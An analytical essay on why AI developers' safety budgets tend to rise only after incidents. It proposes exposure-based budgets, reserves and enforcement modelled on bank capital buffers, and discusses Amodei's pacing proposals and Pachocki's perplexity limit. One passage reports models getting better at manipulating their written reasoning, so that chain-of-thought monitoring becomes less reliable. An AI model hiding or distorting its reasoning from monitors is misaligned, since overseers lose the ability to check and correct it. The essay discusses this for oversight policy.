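After a failure, people who warned about the danger win arguments they used to lose. Journalists, lobby groups and government agencies demand accountability, and safety staff can use that pressure to get what they need. Their influence fades as outsiders lose interest, or when a new executive arrives who wasn't there for the failure.

A failure may raise safety spending because it makes one danger vivid to managers or because it gives safety staff more authority. An auditor can help distinguish these explanations by comparing the projects that managers approved after the incident with those they rejected the year before. If the failure only made one danger vivid, the money will go to that danger, but if safety staff gained authority, managers will also approve old requests that have little to do with the incident.

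This mechanism has less direct evidence than the others. The Columbia commission's recommendations covered NASA's communications and management as well as its operations. That breadth might reflect new authority, but weak management may also have contributed to the accident. The emergency measures that OpenAI and Anthropic took in the summer of 2026 closely matched the failures before them, so they are more consistent with vivid memory of those failures than with new authority.

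### What organisations learn from failures

A reactive budget would be less worrying if organisations reliably learned from each failure and remembered the lesson. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed. According to strategy+business, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. A year after a failure, they retained 89% of what they had learned from it, compared with 34% a year after a success. At that rate, they would lose half of what a failure had taught them in about six years.

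These percentages may be unreliable. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among several that use running totals of past successes and failures to predict the next outcome. Its researchers applied this standard method to random data, in which nobody could have learned anything, and still found strong evidence of learning. This happens partly because successes add up between failures, so success seems to lead to failure when each new failure arrives just as the total reaches its peak for that stretch.

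The researchers then studied American liver transplants. The standard method found about twice as much apparent learning in random data as in the real records. They also used a better method to examine what happened immediately after a death, with data on 111,719 transplants, and found no direct evidence of learning. If one patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, on a base rate of about 1.1%, although the margin of error was wide.

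These points make the 89% figure a poor reason to rely on learning from failures, though they don't refute the launch study, which used its own controls.

### The case for waiting

Reacting to incidents can still be sensible. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued that a company may do well to postpone some security spending until an incident shows where it needs the money. In their argument, waiting has value because a company that hasn't yet bought a safeguard can still choose a different one.

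Suppose a firm knows that its network has exactly one of two weaknesses, each equally likely. A safeguard against each one costs $6 million. If the firm leaves the real weakness open, attackers will break in once, at a cost of $4 million, and the firm will then know which weakness to repair.

Buying both safeguards costs $12 million, half of which goes to one that isn't needed. Waiting costs $10 million, with $4 million for the break-in and $6 million for the right safeguard. Waiting is cheaper as long as the first break-in costs less than the unneeded safeguard. If there is an even chance that attackers never find the weakness, the average cost of waiting falls to $5 million.

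*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes a more general case, showing mathematically that a defender who only reacts can compete with the best fixed defence, even if the attacker knows the defender's strategy completely. Unlike a fixed plan, the paper's reactive strategy also holds up when the defender knows little about what attackers want. But the defender has to learn from all past attacks and not overreact to the latest one.

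AI developers can also learn more from an incident than a town with 50 years of flood records can learn from another flood. A large change in spending after a first break-in may therefore be a reasonable response to new evidence.

### When waiting fails

The firm could also pay to find out which weakness is real before anyone attacks. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) models early security engineering as an investment that makes the defender less uncertain about its weaknesses and raises the attacker's costs. Suppose a test costs $1 million and identifies the real weakness nine times out of ten. The table shows the average total cost of each choice in millions of dollars. Each column after the first changes one assumption.

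| Choice | Original example | Two more break-ins before the repair is ready | 1% chance that the first break-in costs $1 billion | Break-in costs $20 million, including harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy both safeguards | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Buy one at random | 11 | 15 | 16 | 19 |
| Wait for a break-in | 10 | 18 | 20 | 26 |
| Test, then buy one | 8 | 8.8 | 9 | 9.6 |

Waiting goes from second cheapest to most expensive in all three variations. When defences take a long time to build, the firm keeps suffering losses after it knows what is wrong. Developers face the same problem when they have to train reviewers or order computing power. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates organisations that build up their capacity to respond only as incidents become more frequent, severe or costly. In the simulation, part of the damage comes from the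 delay and the rest from a self-reinforcing loop that keeps managers from seeing the risk.

A rare, enormous first loss is worse than its average cost suggests. Testing is the cheapest choice in that column, but it still leaves a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion. A firm that couldn't survive that loss would do better to pay $3 million more for both safeguards. Some losses, such as deaths or stolen model weights, can't be reversed, so what a firm learns from them can only help prevent later ones.

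In the last column, the firm pays only $4 million of the $20 million, so it still prefers waiting to buying both safeguards. Outsiders bear most of the cost of what it learns by waiting.

### Early and late spending in hospitals

Some evidence from healthcare suggests that organisations that spend on security before a breach do better than those that spend after one. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) used data on 2,386 American healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. When they measured security controls by cost, each extra unit of proactive investment went with a 4% lower rate of security failures at any given time. The figure for reactive investment was 0.2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

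This comparison is weaker evidence for spending early than it looks, although Johnson (2013), in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, told healthcare organisations to "stop chasing the past". If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. Kwon and Johnson tried to correct for self-selection, but careful organisations may still differ in ways that a statistical correction can't fully remove.

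Most of the benefit of proactive spending also disappeared among organisations subject to a legal requirement. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* suggests they may have focused on meeting the requirement instead of analysing their own threats.

A later study, reported in Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018), found that using more security technology did not mean fewer breaches. The technology may still have been useful, because better-protected hospitals may detect more breaches or attract more attacks. The hospital evidence modestly favours early spending, but only when hospitals think about what to buy.

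### Signs of a reactive budget

A board or auditor can look for several signs, none of which is conclusive alone.

| Sign | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The budget rises only after incidents | Dates of increases, incidents and jumps in use | The incidents revealed weaknesses that good tests had missed |
| Spending per run falls in quiet years | Budget, runs and model capabilities | Safeguards have become cheaper |
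| New money goes only to the latest kind of failure | New projects and the full list of known risks | The other risks already have good safeguards |
| Managers approve requests they had rejected before an incident | The old and new reasons | The incident changed the estimated risk |
| Near misses don't lead to any work | The near-miss log and the project list | Staff fixed the causes cheaply at the time |
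| Temporary safety staff leave on a date set in advance | Actual protection before and after | They had finished building lasting controls |

The total safety budget can obscure a fall in spending per agent run. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on safety in the year of an incident, $90 million the next year and $80 million in the quiet year after that. The board sees a budget still a third higher than in the incident year. But suppose agent runs grew from 2 million to 4 million and then 8 million over the same period. Spending per run then fell from $30 to $22.50, even as the budget rose by half, and to $10 the year after.

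A drop in spending can also be harmless. The firm with two possible weaknesses buys its safeguard once and stays protected without spending more. Tighter access controls remained after Anthropic's spring effort, even though many of the engineers had probably gone back to their old jobs. An auditor should check what the safeguards still cover as well as what they cost.

Near misses are an especially useful check. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai, a researcher on the launch study, advises organisations to analyse small failures and near misses rather than wait for major ones. He also warns leaders against stigmatising the people involved, since staff who expect blame have reason to keep quiet. If a near-miss log suddenly goes empty, safeguards may have improved, or staff may be afraid to report.

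An auditor may learn the most from the reasons managers gave for the latest budget cut. If they cited a year without incidents, the auditor should ask how many incidents they had expected and how many their monitors would have caught. A developer that averages two incidents a year has about a 14% chance of a year with none by luck. If its monitors catch only half of all incidents, the chance of recording none in a year is about 37%.

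## Rules that raise safety budgets and reserves before failures

A rule written in advance can stop managers from cutting a safety budget after a quiet year, whereas an auditor can only object after the cut. The rule can also make the budget grow as agents do more work, even when nothing has gone wrong. Bank regulators have long experience with such rules, because banks tend to make their worst loans in booms, when low default rates make lending look safe.

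### The countercyclical capital buffer

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a countercyclical buffer to its capital rules. Banks build up this extra capital while credit is growing unusually fast and can draw on it when they suffer losses. Unlike the Basel loss multiplier, the buffer doesn't depend on a bank's own past losses.

The Committee's guide uses the credit-to-GDP gap as its indicator. A national authority divides total lending to households and businesses by GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. If lending equals 126% of GDP and the trend is 120%, the gap is 6 percentage points. The guide puts the buffer at zero for gaps of up to 2 points and at 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for gaps of 10 points or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

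buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

With a gap of 6 points, a bank would need extra capital equal to 1.25% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital.

The authority can depart from the guide. It gives banks up to 12 months to meet an increase in the buffer, but a reduction takes effect immediately. A bank that draws on its buffer can keep lending, but must limit dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending, before most of the expected losses had appeared.

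The credit-to-GDP gap is an imperfect warning. A long boom raises the trend against which the gap is measured, so the gap can stay below zero for years after a crash while new risks build. Several countries now keep the countercyclical capital buffer above zero in ordinary times, and Britain aims for 2%.

### Spain's dynamic provisions

Spain started earlier, in 2000. Its central bank required banks to make provisions for the losses that a portfolio of loans normally produces over a full cycle, even though nobody could yet say which borrowers would default. This is what American accounting rules stop an AI developer from doing. From 2005, the formula was roughly:

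addition to the fund = α × growth in loans + β × all loans − provisions for identified bad loans

Here α is the average loss the bank should expect on new loans, and β is the average yearly charge for bad loans over the cycle. Suppose α is 1%, β is 0.5%, and a bank's loans grow from €100 billion to €120 billion in a good year. If the bank sets aside €0.2 billion for identified bad loans that year, it also adds €0.6 billion to the fund. In a later recession, its loans shrink by €5 billion to €115 billion and it needs €2 billion for bad loans, so it takes about €1.5 billion out of the fund. Three good years of €0.6 billion would cover one such recession year but leave the fund almost empty for the next.

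*Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (2017), by Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, measured the provisions' effects. During the crisis, firms whose banks had one percentage point more in buffers received 9 percentage points more credit, had employment 6 points higher, and were 1 point more likely to survive. The researchers also found that lenders outside the rule, or less affected by it, took over some of the business.

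The fund was far too small for the crisis after 2008. At the end of 2007, Spanish banks' provisions were about 1.3% of their assets. By the end of 2013, more than 13% of loans to Spanish households and companies were in trouble, and Spain had borrowed about €41 billion from Europe's rescue fund to recapitalise its banks. The formula used averages from earlier lending cycles, which included no property crash of that size. An AI developer that estimates its losses from its own short record can miss large losses for the same reason. Spain's provisions also did little to stop the lending boom.

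### Choices for an AI developer

The design below borrows from these two rules. Its AI column is an illustration, and no developer has tested it.

| Choice | In banking | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Credit compared with GDP, or growth in loans | Planned agent runs, weighted by what the model can do and what it can access |
| Floor | A buffer above zero in ordinary times | A minimum safety budget, however little customers use the system |
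| Rate of increase | In a straight line, with up to a year's notice | In proportion to planned runs, before they happen |
| Who may release the reserve | The national authority | A board committee, with the agreement of an outside evaluator |
| How fast protection may fall | At once | Reserve at once, safety budget by at most 10% a quarter |

A developer should treat its reserve and its safety budget differently after an incident. It should spend the reserve promptly, because that is what the reserve is for, but it will probably need a larger safety budget that month to find and repair the fault. A bank regulator can relax a single requirement in a crisis because it wants banks to keep lending, whereas a developer's agents should not keep running at full speed after a break-in.

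The notice period suits AI developers poorly. If runs grow by about 40% a quarter, they roughly quadruple in a year, so a budget based on last year's runs covers only about one-fourth of what the developer needs. Even a three-month delay cuts spending per run by 29%. The developer has to budget from its planned runs and correct for the difference later. It already plans that far ahead when it buys computing power.

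### Two rules over eight quarters

The next example compares two invented developers with the same growth, whose only incidents happen in quarter 5. One has a reactive budget of $10 million a quarter until the incidents, then $60 million, then less each quarter as memories fade. The other follows an exposure rule, spending $10 million per million agent runs, with a minimum of $10 million a quarter. All budgets are in millions of dollars.

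| Quarter | Runs (millions) | Reactive budget | Exposure budget | Reactive, per million runs | Exposure, per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 10 | 14 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 5 (incidents) | 2.0 | 10 | 20 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 60 | 28 | 21.4 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 35 | 40 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
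| 8 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 56 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 18.0 | 167.5 | 188 | 9.3 on average | 10.4 on average |

The totals differ by only 12%, and until the last quarter the reactive developer has spent more, $145 million against $132 million. The timing of the spending differs more. When the incidents happen, the reactive developer is spending half as much per run as the other developer. Three quarters later, it spends less per run than it did before the incidents, even though its budget is more than twice as large.

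Limiting how fast the budget can fall would fix much of this. If the reactive developer could cut its budget by no more than 10% a quarter, it would spend $54 million in quarter 7 and $48.6 million in quarter 8, or about $8.70 per run. But its total would be $212.6 million, more than under the exposure rule, because it would still go through the expensive rush in quarter 6.

Whether the exposure rule is worth its cost depends on how bad incidents are. Suppose the rate of incidents is inversely proportional to spending per run, and is 0.1 per million runs when the developer spends $10 million per million. With R million runs, a budget of B and an average incident cost of C, both in millions of dollars:

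total cost = B + C × R²/B

The reactive developer should then expect 2.8 incidents over the eight quarters, half of them in quarter 8, and the developer using the exposure rule should expect 1.8. The exposure rule prevents one incident for an extra $20.5 million. The reactive developer's combined spending and losses are about $10 million lower if an incident costs $10 million on average, but about $79 million higher if it costs $100 million.

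Under these assumptions, the best budget is R × √C, which supports a rule that sets the budget in proportion to the number of runs. The best price is $3.2 million per million runs if incidents cost $10 million on average, and $10 million per million runs if they cost $100 million on average. An average of about $100 million is quite possible if one incident in 200 costs $20 billion and the rest cost $10 million. A developer that adopts an exposure rule therefore still needs to estimate its worst losses to choose the price.

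The same developer could build its reserve in a similar way, paying $5 million into a fund for every million runs. It would have $28 million by the end of quarter 5. If that quarter's incidents cost $40 million, the fund would be $12 million short. By the end of quarter 8 it would have collected $90 million, more than half of it in the last two quarters. A fund that grows with use is therefore weakest early in a period of rapid growth. A $20 million deposit at the start would be enough to cover the shortfall here. Neither the fund nor the deposit would make a noticeable difference in a $20 billion event.

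### Amodei's waiting period and thresholds

Proposals for AI also try to increase protection before failures, but by restricting progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for common safety standards among companies in democratic countries and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei's two reasons were AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

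An incident therefore helped prompt the proposal, just as the 2008 crisis prompted the Basel buffer. But the proposal is still forward-looking, because Amodei based his argument on what a later swarm might do. By his own account, the actual attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

In November he added a waiting period during which a new model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models. The period would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", in a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Mathur reports that this version exempts work on security, alignment and safety once the company has cleared the model for internal use.

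The delay this causes is shorter than the waiting period, because researchers can continue with older models. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days costs:

days lost = W × (1 − 1/s)

If a model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets research back 45 days, and the 14-day wait sets it back seven. If the model speeds up research tenfold, the 90-day wait sets it back 81 days. If the model adds only 10%, the setback is about eight days. The rule therefore becomes stricter as AI contributes more to its own development, without anyone having to change the number, which is an advantage over a fixed delay.

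Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop building such systems, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before people could lose control. If no progress happened during the waits, they would add 84 days. If new models only doubled the speed of research, the waits would add 42 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 180 to 270. His criticism is fair if the aim is to postpone a catastrophe, but 14 days could still be an informative trial of whether a company can keep a new model away from its own researchers.

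Amodei's capability thresholds, by contrast, would mean "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve correspondingly, as ABC News quotes him. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed opinion piece, says a government agency would set the thresholds and the matching requirements. The agency could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

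Neither rule sets aside money for people an AI system harms. A reserve pays for some of the damage afterwards but leaves the developer free to continue. A waiting period gives staff time to examine a model before the developer uses it to speed up work on the next one. A threshold makes safety work a condition of proceeding, so it can raise the safety budget without naming an amount. Suppose a blocked model would bring in $10 million a day in profit, and spending another $60 million on monitoring would satisfy the agency 20 days sooner. The developer gains $200 million by spending the $60 million, so it has reason to start before anyone blocks the model.

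The developer would still need a reserve. Amodei, as quoted by thezvi, says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that companies should be held responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

Anthropic's latest voluntary measures resemble thresholds more than waiting periods. ABC News reports that the company will extend the six-week delay if safety progress by January falls short, and according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".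 A legal rule would be harder to withdraw than these voluntary measures if the company had a bad quarter.

### Pachocki's shared limit

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). They would not exceed that limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman backed the idea.

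Pachocki would measure capability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values of the metric mean better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to resolve open mathematics problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which would be about 50%. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that this range is his extrapolation, not a proposed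 ceiling.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which staff or automated systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's main way of checking how its training carries over to new situations. He says it is becoming less reliable because models reason more often while talking to people and other systems, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. A developer that waited for this monitoring to fail before raising its safety budget might not notice the failure.

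The proposal doesn't yet specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). These omissions matter more than the choice of metric because a developer can't budget for an undefined standard.

Like Amodei's thresholds, Pachocki's limit would restrict what a company may build, and it provides no money to cover losses. Its advantage is that a developer can measure perplexity before turning a model into a product, whereas a count of agent runs stays at zero until the model is in use. A safety budget could take both measures into account.

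A single limit also requires nothing from a developer just short of it. A schedule like the Basel buffer's would avoid this. To use invented percentages, a developer might devote 5% of its research compute to safety at a log-perplexity of 0.80 and 25% at 0.70, with the share rising linearly in between. A model at 0.76 would require 13%. The developer would then have to expand its safety work as it approached the limit, which is when it needs to develop the new monitoring.

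### Gaming the rules and choosing the wrong indicator

Developers will try to reduce the spending a rule requires. If the required budget depends on the number of agent runs, a developer could combine four short runs into one long one. In quarter 8 of the example, that would cut the count from 5.6 million to 1.4 million and the required budget from $56 million to $14 million, with no change in what the agents do. Basing the budget on the computing power agents use, or the actions they take, would make this harder. Developers could also relabel product work as safety work. Keeping dual-purpose work on a separate line, and recalculating last year's figures after any change of definition, would at least reveal this.

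Written reports are probably easier to game than numbers. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, and says Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually uses. He concludes that such reports work only for companies that respect their spirit, which seems a little too pessimistic if an outside evaluator can compare the report with what staff do.

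An honest developer can still tie its safety budget to the wrong indicator. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the company's progress came from later training and from reasoning. A safety budget based on perplexity alone would have stayed almost flat while the models became far more capable.

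Companies' scores are hard to compare partly because developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided both problems by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own test set, divided into tokens the same way, and reported a score of 0.819. Two companies can therefore produce comparable figures if one shares its test. Comparability between companies matters less for a developer's own budget, because the developer only has to track its own models over time.

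Indicators also go out of date. Hot Air quotes a complaint that sample legislation Anthropic circulated defines frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, when current ones use about 10^27. If that is right, the definition would cover models trained with about 1% of the compute that current frontier models use. Such a threshold would need regular updating to avoid imposing the costs of a frontier rule on much smaller developers.

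In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends if-then commitments, which are promises to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. He sees them as rough first versions that companies should try out and revise, because fully rigorous rules could take decades to develop. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the questions those frameworks leave open.

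This is a good argument for starting with an imperfect indicator. But revising a rule can also weaken it, and four leading developers had loosened or dropped commitments to pause by July 2026. A sensible compromise is to let managers tighten a rule immediately but require notice, published reasons and outside agreement before they relax it. It would also help to use several indicators and apply the highest level of protection that any of them triggers, although this would cost more.

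### Competition and wasted spending

If only one developer follows a strict rule, it may lose customers to another that doesn't. Spain's experience suggests this is a realistic concern, because less affected lenders took some of the business. According to Mathur, Amodei makes the related argument that voluntary commitments are insufficient because even if most developers followed safety standards, one that did not could put the public at risk.

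Some rules put a developer at a much greater competitive disadvantage than others. Money in a reserve still belongs to the developer, which loses only the extra return it could have earned elsewhere. A $500 million reserve that earns 4% when the business could have made 10% costs $30 million a year. Giving up a month's lead on a rival may cost far more. A developer that wants to act first can therefore start with a reserve at fairly low cost, although the reserve won't prevent an accident.

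Common rules reduce the disadvantage for everyone they cover. Hot Air objects that American legislation would bind only American laboratories while Chinese ones continue to release strong models. Bank regulators partly address the same problem in the Basel buffer through what they call reciprocity. A foreign bank has to hold the buffer for its loans in a country that has imposed it, so it gains no advantage there from being based elsewhere. A government could similarly apply an exposure rule to every developer that sells agents in its market. The objection would still hold for training and internal use abroad, which the rule would not cover, and for models with public weights, which nobody can easily stop people from downloading.

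A rule can also force a developer to spend money it can't use well. The exposure rule requires $56 million in quarter 8, twice as much as in quarter 6. If the developer can hire and equip people for only $40 million of useful work, the other $16 million might go to consultants' reports that nobody uses. A better rule would let the developer put the $16 million in its reserve or spend it on outside research, and explain why it couldn't spend more. It should not let the developer return the money to the product budget.

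Safeguards may also become cheaper, which would eventually make a fixed price per run too high. The developer could ask to lower the price if tests show that incidents per run have fallen, but a period without incidents should not be enough on its own. In the example, if the true rate were 0.1 incidents per million runs, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing none in five million runs.

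### Enforcing a safety budget

A safety team may not receive the compute it was budgeted, as happened with OpenAI's 20% pledge. With protected compute, a scheduling system would reserve a share of the company's chips for safety work, so safety staff wouldn't have to ask managers for them. Product teams could borrow unused chips only if safety staff could take them back immediately. The system would also produce a log that an auditor could compare with the budget.

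The board could approve the rule once a year and vote on every exception. A vote requires directors to record a reason, though it doesn't make them independent of commercial pressure. Minutes that give "no incidents this year" as the reason for a cut would be useful evidence for an auditor, and possibly for a court. The board should also hear directly from the head of safety, because managers who want a cut may present only the figures that support it.

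Evaluators who work inside the company can check whether the money and chips reach the safety teams. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October. Six researchers can't follow the work of more than 5,000 people, but checking a budget is fairly quick if the records are good. Restrictions meant to protect intellectual property would also hinder a budget check less than a review of training methods.

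Audits under Illinois SB 315, a state measure aimed at frontier developers, could add a legal check if auditors look at resources as well as written policies. A company might follow its safety policy exactly and still have only three people reviewing alerts when it needs thirty. An auditor could detect this by comparing how many alerts came in with how many staff investigated, and by asking how long each alert waited.

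The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits a signatory's management to overseeing whether the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The Code gives no amounts, which leaves room for companies of different sizes but also makes it difficult to prove that a budget is too small. An exposure rule could fill that gap by requiring a developer to publish its price per run, show how it estimated the losses behind that price, and let regulators challenge the estimate.

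Pachocki would go further and make companies' own safety frameworks widely mandated standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Neither proposal sets a safety budget, but an agency that can block a model has more power to make a developer set one than an auditor who can only publish criticism.

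A rule also needs a consequence for falling short, preferably one that reduces the danger. A fine takes money from a developer that may already be spending too little on safety. Banks that fall below their buffer have to limit payments to shareholders and staff, and a developer could face similar limits while its reserve was too small. If its safety budget was too small, the rule could require it to run fewer agents. At $10 million per million runs, the reactive developer's $22.5 million budget in quarter 8 would support 2.25 million runs. It would have to raise its budget or cancel 3.35 million of the 5.6 million runs it had planned.
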